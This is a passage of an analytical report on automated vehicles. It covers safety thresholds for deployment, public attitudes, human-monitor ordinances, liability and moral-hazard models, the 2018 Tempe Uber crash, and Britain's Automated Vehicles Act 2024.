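The argument for early deployment is that automated cars become safer with experience on the road, and that people replace their cars slowly, so a late start delays the benefit for decades. The second reason seems to matter more in these two futures, since early deployment makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner but puts them on sale 20 years sooner.

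The case for deploying widely early on is therefore weaker for taxis than for private cars. A company that owns its fleet can run a few hundred vehicles while the software is mediocre and expand quickly once it is good. Waiting would also lead to few additional deaths at first. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, cite an official estimate of 36,640 American road deaths in 2025. If cars that were 10% safer covered 5% of all miles, they would prevent about 180 of those deaths a year. In the model, nearly all the lives are saved later, so early deployment is worthwhile only if the cars keep improving.

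A 10% margin is also extremely hard to verify. By a standard statistical test, a fleet would have to drive more than 20 billion miles to show a 10% reduction in deaths, and about 70 million miles to show the same reduction in injury crashes. Kalra herself raised the problem of knowing when a car has reached a given threshold. A rule that allowed cars onto the road once they were 10% better than human drivers would in practice allow some that were worse.

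RAND explains that the model calculates the consequences of whatever its user assumes about adoption and improvement; it does not predict what will happen. Kalra thought the right threshold for deployment probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. Her husband was president of Nuro, an automated-vehicle company, at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.

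### How much safer people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that most people want a much larger safety margin than 10%. Shariff and colleagues asked 873 Americans how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% said they would ride in one 10% safer than the average driver. A 2018 study in *Risk Analysis* found that the public wanted automated vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, according to Security Magazine's *Survey Says Self Driving Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities*.

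Part of the explanation is that people overrate their own driving. The full survey also asked another 872 people the same question about a human driver. Across both groups, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. To someone who believes that, a car 10% better than average seems worse than driving themselves. The researchers then told half of 1,925 online participants that most people overestimate themselves, and those participants rated their own driving about 12 percentile points lower. They also became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but not detectably less demanding of automated cars. On average, participants wanted an automated taxi to be safer than 79% of drivers, against 68% for a human one.

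Supporters of early deployment can object that these answers concern hypothetical cars. Shariff and colleagues accept this limitation and add that passengers often become comfortable quickly after getting in. In a February 2026 survey, 40% of adults who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not (Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026)). Experience may explain some of this gap, but people who were already comfortable are also more likely to have taken a ride.

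Even proof that driverless cars are much safer may not win people over. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is already more than a fivefold improvement, though its record on deaths is still too short to judge. Yet when YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 which taxi they would choose if cost and convenience were equal, 78% chose a human driver and 9% a driverless car. Opinium found a similar split in Britain in April 2026, 71% to 8%.

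Willingness to ride is the wrong measure for deciding what to allow on the road, because nervous passengers can take another taxi. Regulators need to protect the people who can't avoid the car, and those people may judge it differently. Rafe and Das cite a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did.

### Fair shares of the risk

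Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, which published 20 rules in 2017. The commission said authorities should license automated systems only if the systems promise to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a "positive balance of risks". This basic test resembles Kalra and Groves's lower threshold. But the commission also put the protection of individuals ahead of other utilitarian aims and said that people who create mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

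In its 2020 report on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles, an expert group advising the European Commission also asked that these vehicles cause no more physical harm overall than conventional driving. It added the aim that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, should face more risk than before.

Suppose an ADS would cut deaths inside cars from 70 to 40 a year but raise pedestrian deaths from 20 to 25. Total deaths would fall from 90 to 65, so the system has a positive balance of risks, but it fails the expert group's test because pedestrian deaths rise. Someone who looks only at total deaths will object that applying the test would lead to 25 more deaths a year. The group's defenders can answer that these are rarely the only two options. A manufacturer could keep the ADS off streets with many pedestrians, or make it slow down there, and so prevent most of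 the same deaths without adding new ones.

The expert group's test is hard to apply. The more categories an assessor checks, the more likely one is to look worse by chance, and for small groups such as wheelchair users there may never be enough data. Waymo's record suggests that automated city taxis can pass the test for the main categories, since its taxis have a far lower rate of injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do. The test is more likely to matter for systems whose main benefit is the user's free time.

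Others argue that the people exposed to the risk should consent to it. Nobody can ask every pedestrian, and pedestrians never agreed to the risk from drunk drivers either. A community can still consent through its elected representatives. In a University of Texas at Austin survey, three in four Americans said communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. But a majority may then refuse a service that reduces risk for everyone, or one that matters most to a minority who can't drive.

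### Proposals to require a human on board

Several American cities and states have considered requiring a person in every driverless vehicle. As of the latest reports, none of the proposals in the table had become law.

| Where | Proposal | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | A licensed "human monitor" in the driver's seat of every robotaxi from October 2027 | Council passed it 7–6 on 1 October 2026; the mayor vetoed it the next day; an attempt to override the veto failed on 15 October |
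| Minnesota | A human operator in each vehicle while the state develops its policy | Stalled in a House committee in March 2026 |
| Boston | A study of drivers' jobs first, then a safety operator in each vehicle | Proposed in October 2025 |
| California | A safety operator in heavy driverless lorries | The legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024; the governor vetoed both |

The Workers Drive Minneapolis ordinance would have required driverless vehicles to carry a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, within immediate reach of the steering, brakes and accelerator (FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*). Waymo called it a de facto ban. The mayor vetoed the ordinance, and the city council's vote to override him failed with seven of the nine votes needed (CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle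 ordinance*).

Its sponsor, Robin Wonsley, defended it on grounds of public safety and the jobs of immigrant workers. At the September hearings she said the livelihoods of nearly 10,000 drivers in the city were at stake (Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*). Both concerns are legitimate, but they call for different evidence and different rules. One way to separate them is to ask whether supporters would still want the monitor if the cars proved much safer without one. Wonsley's plans suggest that many would. Before the override vote, she said that if it failed she would propose another resolution centred on rideshare workers' jobs (FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*).

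The reported terms of the ordinance are better suited to protecting jobs than to safety. They covered a licence and a wage, but a safety rule would also need training, shift limits and a check that the monitor was watching the road. Without these, a monitor in a car that almost never makes a mistake would be in much the same position as the lone operator in the Uber crash. The reported terms also did not tie the requirement to the cars' crash record.

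Mayor Jacob Frey compared the monitors to lift attendants, whose jobs disappeared when people learned to press the buttons themselves. He also argued that a monitor would remove the benefits of driverless cars for some riders, citing disabled residents whose drivers had refused a wheelchair or a service dog, and people who feared assault by a driver (CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*). The point about assault is stronger, because a monitor would still be a stranger in the car, whereas a monitor paid by the hour has less reason to turn away a wheelchair user than a driver who chooses their own fares.

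Cost-benefit analysis does not support the jobs argument, because it counts a monitor's wage as a cost. The US Department of Transportation tells grant applicants that job creation is a separate question and does not count as an additional benefit. That accounting is sound, but its term for labour saved leaves out the real cost to a driver who loses their income and spends months looking for work. The public cares about job losses separately from safety. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 American adults that found low confidence in both the cars' driving and their effect on jobs. Wali, named as the study's author in HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars*, argues that raising awareness of the technology can't address worries about employment.

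When a car doesn't need a human monitor, a city can help drivers for less money by charging a per-mile fee than by putting them in the car. Even at about $16 an hour, close to Minneapolis's minimum wage, a monitor in a car averaging 15 mph costs a little over $1 a mile. A fee of 20 cents a mile would raise $200,000 per million miles for retraining or income support. In July 2026, a committee of Portland's city council discussed per-mile fees, driver-retraining fees and caps on fleet size (OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026)).

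Snow would have been a better safety argument in Minneapolis, because Waymo's published record comes from cities that get little of it. A rule based on that gap would require trained operators during a company's first winter, have the company report what would have happened without each intervention, and let it remove the operators once the results were good enough.

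## How responsibility shifts and why that can reduce care

Drivers and companies choose how much care to take based partly on who will pay if something goes wrong. A cost-benefit comparison leaves this out because it treats the crash rate of each arrangement as fixed. Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes less care because another party bears part of the cost of the harm. The term comes from insurance, where a homeowner with full theft cover has less reason to lock the door.

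### How a driver's care depends on their share of the loss

Suppose a driver chooses how much care, x, to take over a year, for example by checking the mirrors and leaving the phone alone. Each unit of care costs c in effort. A crash has probability p(x), which falls as x rises, though by less with each extra unit. A crash causes a loss L, and the driver bears a share s of it. The driver then minimises

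cx + p(x)sL

and adds care until one more unit costs as much as it saves:

c = −p′(x)sL

If s falls, the right-hand side shrinks, and the last few units of care are no longer worth the effort. The driver reduces their care until reducing it further would raise the risk enough to matter to them.

To use invented numbers, if a unit of care costs $1, the loss is $1 million, and p(x) = 0.01/x, the driver chooses x = 100√s.

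| Share of the loss the driver bears | Units of care | Chance of a crash in a year | Cost of care plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | $200 |
| 25% | 50 | 1 in 5,000 | $250 |
| 4% | 20 | 1 in 2,000 | $520 |

In the last row the driver's own expected cost is only $40. Other people bear the remaining $480.

A better car also reduces care, but for a different reason. Suppose new software cuts the chance of a crash to a quarter at every level of care, and the driver still bears the whole loss. The driver again reduces care to 50 units, but crashes become half as frequent as before, at 1 in 20,000. Nobody should object to this reduction in care, because the driver is saving effort that the software has made less useful.

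A driver who overestimates the software can be more likely to crash than in the old car. If the driver believes the software has cut the risk to a hundredth, they will take only 10 units of care, and the true chance of a crash will be 1 in 4,000. Moral hazard does not explain this, because the driver would pay for every dollar of harm.

### Dividing one loss between two parties

Now suppose the manufacturer also chooses its own level of care, y, such as extra testing or better sensors, at $1 a unit, and the chance of a crash is 1/(xy). Total cost is lowest when both parties take 100 units of care. If the law makes each pay half of any loss, each weighs the full cost of its own care against half of the benefit. Both then take about 79 units, and crashes become about 59% more frequent, even though together they pay for all the harm.

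The driver and the manufacturer each have the right incentive to take care only if each faces the whole loss, so their shares would have to add up to 200%, but compensation for one victim adds up to only 100%. If the driver pays all of it, the driver has the right incentive but the manufacturer has none.

The law professor Steven Shavell found a similar problem in crashes between two fully automated cars in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). In his example, two owners each lose $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. Under strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, each owner compensates the other and ends up $25,000 worse off, the same as with no liability at all. Making the manufacturers strictly liable changes little in his model, because they pass the cost on to buyers, who again face only half of the total.

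His solution is for each owner to pay their $25,000 to the state. Each then bears the full $50,000, counting their own loss and the payment. With the driver and manufacturer above, one could pay the victim $1 million and the other could pay the state the same amount. Both would then choose 100 units of care.

Under Shavell's scheme, two car owners who crash would not compensate each other, and he expects them to insure their own losses. They could also save $50,000 between them by hiding the crash. Shavell thinks electronic records would prevent this for automated cars, but he is less sure that the scheme is worthwhile for other accidents. If one party suffers nearly all the harm, as a pedestrian does, ordinary strict liability already makes the other party pay for nearly all of it.

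### Fault rules and insurance

A fault rule can give both the driver and the manufacturer the right incentive without any payment to the state. Suppose a court makes the driver pay the whole loss if they took less than 100 units of care, and otherwise makes the manufacturer pay. The driver takes 100 units of care to avoid paying. The manufacturer then expects to pay for every remaining crash, so it takes 100 units too. *Liability for Robots* also analyses ways to combine fault rules with strict liability.

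This works only if the court sets a standard that people can meet. Vigilance research suggests that few people can keep up 100 units of attention for hours while a car steers itself. If nobody can, the driver will always fall short and pay the damages, and liability law will give the manufacturer no reason to make the car safer. Buyers could still give it one, since people who expect to bear the losses should pay more for a safer car, as Shavell points out. But buyers would have to be able to tell which car is safer, and pedestrians have no say in which car a buyer picks.

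Fault rules also require courts to know what a careful manufacturer would have done. Shavell doubts that a court could correctly decide whether sensors should detect black ice or how thoroughly a company should test a new material. Strict liability leaves those decisions to the manufacturer, which has more information.

Insurance reduces the driver's share further. A driver with a $1,000 excess bears 0.1% of a $1 million loss, and in the worked example would take about 3 units of care and crash more than 30 times as often. Insured drivers clearly don't behave like that, because they also fear injury, prosecution and killing someone, so a model that includes only money greatly exaggerates the effect.

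Insurers can restore some of the incentive to take care by charging for risky behaviour rather than waiting for a crash. Shavell expects them to base premiums for automated cars on mileage and on the risk per mile. A supervising driver's attention is harder to price. An insurer could use data from the car's driver-monitoring camera, but the data show only where the driver is looking.

### When other drivers rely on automated cars

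People outside an automated car may also take less care around it. Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, modelled traffic in which human drivers share the road with fully automated cars. A lawmaker first sets the standards of care, a manufacturer then chooses how good its sensors will be, and human drivers finally choose how carefully to drive. After a crash between a human driver H and an automated car A, the human's share of the loss is

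s = (σ_H / c_H) / (σ_H / c_H + σ_A / c_A)

where c is the care each took and σ is the standard the lawmaker set for each. If the standards are equal and the automated car took twice as much care, the human pays two-thirds. If the lawmaker halves the human's standard, the human pays half.

In the simulations, human drivers took less care when they met an automated car than when they met another human driver. Their care fell further as automated cars spread, until automated cars made up about 70% of traffic. Total crashes still fell, because the automated cars' extra care more than made up for the drop in human care. But if the manufacturer cared mainly about the cost of its sensors, the automated cars were less careful than the humans, and adding more of them made the roads more dangerous until they reached about 40% of traffic.

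The best liability rule changed too. Once automated cars made up more than half of traffic, the lawmaker did best by holding them to a stricter standard than human drivers. A very strict standard from the start also made the cars safer, but Di and colleagues warn that it could hold back the technology.

They use "moral hazard" to mean any fall in care that follows an improvement in other people's care. This is broader than the usual meaning and includes the harmless case of a driver who relaxes because the road really is safer. They model drivers with equations and use no behavioural data on how people respond to automated cars. They also deliberately left out Level 2 and Level 3 systems, because those would need a model of how people and automation interact. The work therefore shows how incentives could shift, but it can't show how much less care a supervising driver would take.

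### Moral hazard or plain inattention

A supervising driver may look at a phone for different reasons, and a heavier penalty would help with only one of them.

| Why the driver takes less care | Likely effect of a heavier penalty | What might work better |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else will pay for a crash | More care | Nothing else may be needed |
| The driver overestimates the car | Little, because the driver expects no crash | Honest names and instructions; practice with failures |
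| Attention lapses without any decision | Little | Steering that keeps the driver involved; monitoring; breaks |

For private drivers, the evidence mostly supports the second and third explanations. The people filmed asleep in their Teslas were risking their own lives, and no insurer can take over that loss. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment, drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at because they expected the car to avoid it. In George and colleagues' simulator study of overtaking, how responsible drivers felt had no clear relation to how often they intervened.

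Liability might still have some effect. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004) that traffic deaths rose in American states that adopted no-fault insurance, which limits what drivers owe for injuring others. Other studies have found no clear effect, and all of these studies concern people who were driving rather than supervising an automated vehicle. An insurer could test the effect on supervising drivers more directly by changing the excess for a random group of customers and comparing how often in-car cameras detect them and other customers looking away.

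Fear for one's own life is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because it mainly prevents crashes that would hurt the driver. The driver of a two-tonne car who hits a pedestrian usually escapes serious injury.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system was approaching at about 44 mph, on its second lap of a test route, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

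| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the ADS classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The ADS switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The ADS classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | The ADS classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
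| 1.2 | The ADS classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, could no longer steer around her, and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The ADS sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her |

The sensors had therefore detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the ADS changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

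Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the ADS time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert during it. After the delay, the ADS would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely. On a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up force, braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 17 mph.

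Volvo's automatic braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its automatic braking on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

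The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera in the car showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes before impact, she looked down 23 times. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. She told investigators she had been attending to the system's tablet, but its records show that it required nothing from her and that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

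The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. An operator who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 8 m/s² could have stopped in time if she had noticed Herzberg about 2.7 seconds before impact. Herzberg becomes visible in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night could see considerably further than the camera.

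### What Uber had left to one person

The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the ADS driving, and Uber's test fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber told its operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It could check recordings to see whether they did, but rarely looked. It had never reprimanded this operator, and had given her a performance reward for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017.

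Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while Cruise still used two, and that the unit testing Uber's cars in Tempe had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The tablet had simplified the monitoring work, but the NTSB concluded that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard.

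The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign legal blame, and American law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages.

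In 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (quoted in Di and colleagues). Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber seems mainly to have underestimated the risk, much as its operator did. The NTSB's finding that Uber had not adequately recognised the danger of complacency fits this explanation better than it fits moral hazard. Uber's software relied on an operator who then took the criminal blame, but the company faced consequences too. Employers usually have to pay for harm their staff cause at work, and Uber quickly settled with members of Herzberg's family, suspended its tests and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

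After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time, kept Volvo's automatic braking available and allowed its own system to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. It could have made most of these changes before the crash. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

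### Makers who rely on drivers

Moral hazard is a more plausible problem when a manufacturer sells a Level 2 car to the public, because the supervising driver is a customer rather than an employee. The manufacturer tells the driver to watch the road and can point to that instruction after a crash. George and colleagues cite evaluations of commercial systems in which drivers had a poor understanding of what the car could do, while manufacturers used disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility.

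Manufacturers also make these decisions in meetings with engineers and lawyers, so they are more likely than a tired driver to respond to liability. The evidence for this is indirect. Tesla strengthened its checks on Autopilot drivers after a federal investigation, which suggests that ordinary liability had not been enough, though Tesla may have judged the risk differently. Level 3 cars, whose makers can't rely on the driver to watch the road, have backup brakes and steering and run at lower speeds. But UN rules require much of that, so it is hard to tell what their makers would have done because of liability alone.

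Good supervisors can hide an automated vehicle's faults. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a study by Chu and colleagues (2023) of 26 safety drivers, who coped with faulty software by braking early, taking over before they had to and sharing tips. They took extra care, whereas moral hazard predicts that they would take less. The sociologist Jack Stilgoe has pointed out that such workarounds can conceal design flaws from manufacturers and regulators.

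### Fleet operators who rely on remote staff

A company that designs the ADS, owns the taxis and employs the remote assistants will usually bear the cost of a crash, whichever of these failed. Because it has no other party to share the loss with, its only reason to choose cheap advice over better software is how much each costs and how much harm each prevents. This incentive weakens if the company hires the assistants from another firm and the contract makes that firm pay for their mistakes. The taxi company could then save money by having its vehicles request advice more often, and the contractor could save money by answering faster.

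The assistants risk no injury and usually no money. Their carefulness will depend on what their employer rewards, such as quick answers or correct ones. No public evidence, including what investigators have published about the school bus in Austin, shows whether having so little at risk makes them careless. A company could find out by telling half of its assistants that their answers to test scenes will set a vehicle in motion, then comparing their errors with those of the other half.

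### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex system fails, the blame can fall on the human operator nearest to the accident, even though that person had only limited control. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the operator takes the blame, the system and the company behind it are protected.

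One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had little chance to practise because of the automation.

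The idea only partly fits the operator in Tempe. She was the only person convicted, although the NTSB also found serious failures at Uber. But she had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and probably enough time to use them, and she chose to watch a television show. The idea better fits a supervising driver who is watching the road when the car suddenly steers towards the cones at roadworks, or a remote assistant who answers an ambiguous question based on a blurred picture.

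Elish's term helps identify such cases before a crash, but judging whether someone had too little control to be fairly blamed requires evidence about what an ordinary person could have done in the time available. Misplaced blame is unfair to the individual, and it also weakens the manufacturer's incentive, as in the worked example. If the driver absorbs the whole loss, the manufacturer has less reason to fix the software, and the next driver will face the same fault.

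### Whom people blame

Two sets of experiments suggest that the public puts too much of the blame on drivers. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, only the second driver made a mistake, overriding a correct decision and causing the death. In others, the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it.

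When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. This held whether the human was supervising the machine, as in a Level 2 car, or the machine was supervising the human. So the human having the final say can't fully explain the difference.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers, Siebert and colleagues tested whether people make allowances for how hard supervision is. Participants judged crashes of partly automated cars and rated how able the driver had been to prevent them. They recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver more than the car or its manufacturer.

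Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that national safety rules may work better than letting courts set the standard. The experiments don't fully support this, because people who read a few sentences about an imaginary crash may judge differently from jurors who hear weeks of evidence about how a company designed and advertised its system. A Florida jury did hold Tesla partly liable for the death of Naibel Benavides. But most crashes never reach a jury, and first impressions may well affect whom the police investigate and which claims an insurer settles.

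### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is meant to specify what a system needs for someone to be fairly blamed for its actions. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it precisely by two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Uber's car failed this condition because everyone involved had a reason not to hit a person crossing the road, wherever she crossed, but the software responded to that reason only near crosswalks. A system can meet the condition without obeying the person nearest to it. For example, a car that prevents a late driver from speeding past a school may meet it better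 than one that allows it.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use can properly answer for what the system does. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for it. A driver who got no training and never learned that the car can miss a motorcyclist does not meet the condition, even if an investigator can identify who was in the seat. An engineer or manager who knew about the weakness might meet it instead.

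Neither condition requires a person at the wheel. A driverless taxi could in principle meet both if it responds well to what matters on the road and its designers understand its limits and take responsibility for them, while a Level 2 car with a driver could fail both. Adding a human supervisor therefore does not guarantee meaningful control, and may only give people someone to blame.

The main objection is that nobody has a good way to measure it. George and colleagues, who work on the idea themselves, call the methods for evaluating it underdeveloped. Earlier attempts analysed crashes, which leaves out most of what happens between driver and car, or used interviews that were not designed to measure it. Their questionnaire asked drivers to rate, among other things, whether they had enough control and whether the car understood their intentions. Drivers rated the car's understanding lower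 when they and the automation pushed against each other on the wheel. But such ratings measure how much control drivers feel they have, and in the same study the drivers who reacted later felt more in control.

The theory also doesn't specify how reliably a car must respond to a reason, or whose reasons count when a passenger, a manufacturer and a pedestrian want different things, so a regulator couldn't refuse approval because a car scored too low on tracking.

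An assessor can still use the tracing condition without a score. For each serious failure the manufacturer can foresee, the safety case should name the person expected to prevent the harm and show that this person would know about the problem and have the time and means to act. For a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Uber could have named only one operator, who would have received an alert only a fifth of a second before impact.

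## Who answers in law when an automated vehicle causes harm

After the Tempe crash killed Elaine Herzberg, Uber settled with members of her family and a court sentenced the safety operator. Asking who is responsible for a crash may mean asking any of four legal questions.

| Question | Who raises it | What they usually have to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compensates the victim? | The victim | Carelessness, a defective product or, under some laws, only that the vehicle caused the harm | Money, normally from an insurer |
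| Who answers for a broken traffic rule? | The police or a local authority | That a driver broke the rule | A fine or penalty points |
| Who is guilty of a crime? | A prosecutor | That a particular person committed an offence, beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, probation or a driving ban |
| Who answers to the regulator? | The vehicle authority | That a company broke a condition of its approval | An order, a penalty or loss of the approval |

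When a vehicle has no driver, a victim can still claim compensation, because somebody owns the vehicle and usually insures it. Traffic fines and driving offences are harder to apply, because they assume that a person was driving. Unless the law has changed, police who see a driverless taxi run a red light may have nobody to charge.

### How Britain replaces the driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* starts by separating vehicles that drive themselves from those that only assist a driver. The Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel "autonomously", meaning that equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car can't qualify however well it drives, because its driver has to watch the road.

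Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company generally responsible for ensuring that it drives safely and legally. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, a law firm's guide, gives the manufacturer as an example. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence with a person in control, it counts as a traffic infraction under the Act, regardless of anyone's state of mind. The minister can then order the company to prevent a repeat, make it compensate other road users, impose a penalty, or suspend the authorisation. Regulations will cap the penalty and may link the cap to the company's turnover.

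These are civil sanctions. The Act doesn't make the company guilty of dangerous driving when its vehicle drives dangerously.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the fallback user, whom it calls the user-in-charge, from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the system is driving. In other respects she counts as the driver, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed. Switching the system on when the vehicle is in an obviously dangerous state is also an offence, and she could go to prison for life if somebody dies as a result.

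### When the user's duties return

A transition demand starts a "transition period", which must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The vehicle must keep driving safely and legally during this period. When the period ends, the vehicle must alert the user again and deal safely with the situation if she has not responded. Her immunity normally ends when the period does.

Suppose the woman on the motorway has ten seconds to take over driving before the roadworks. If an offence occurs, her legal position depends on when it happens and what caused it.

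| What happens after the demand | Is she immune from prosecution for the driving? |
|---|---|
| After 8 seconds, before she has taken over, the car hits a road worker | Yes |
| She takes over after 6 seconds, and the car hits the worker after 9 | Only if the collision results from what the car did earlier, and not also from careless driving by her |
| She does nothing, and after 12 seconds the car hits the worker because it has not dealt safely with her silence, as its authorisation requires | Yes |
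| She does nothing, and after 12 seconds the car stops illegally, though it has done all its authorisation requires | No; the law treats her as a driver who did nothing |

The second case is the hardest, because three seconds after taking over she may still not be watching the road normally. The Act's test is what a careful and competent driver could reasonably do "in the circumstances", so a court can allow for this but doesn't have to.

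She also has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, and she will mostly need the vehicle's own records to do so. If she claims that the car did not deal safely with her failure to respond, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

### Operators, safety information and marketing

For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act allows the government to license operators. A licensed operator would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Running a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, unless it has both an authorised system and a licensed operator, can be punished by up to two years in prison, or up to life if the vehicle kills someone.

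The self-driving entity avoids sanctions for a traffic infraction only if the operator's breach of its own duties was the sole cause. Bad remote advice would rarely be the sole cause. In the Austin school bus incident, for example, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, but the taxi had also sent an ambiguous question and then acted on the reply.

A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information it is required to provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A company can't go to prison, but a senior manager who consented to the offence also commits the basic offence, as does the individual nominated to answer for the information,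 unless that individual took all reasonable precautions. These seem to be the Act's best-targeted penalties, since a fault may be known only to people inside the company.

There are two marketing offences, each with a maximum sentence of two years. One covers using restricted terms, which the government will list, for vehicles it has not authorised as automated. The other covers any commercial message likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The name "Full Self-Driving" might break the second rule even if it were not on the list, though Tesla could argue that adding "(Supervised)" prevents confusion.

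### The insurer's part, and what is in force

Part 1 of Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable to compensate victims when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. The rule also applies when the vehicle only partly caused the accident. The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer, according to HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018).

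The person in charge can also claim for their own injuries. The main exception, as Johnson (2023) explains in *Insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, is when they caused the accident entirely by negligently letting the car drive itself when it shouldn't have. Other victims of such an accident still receive compensation.

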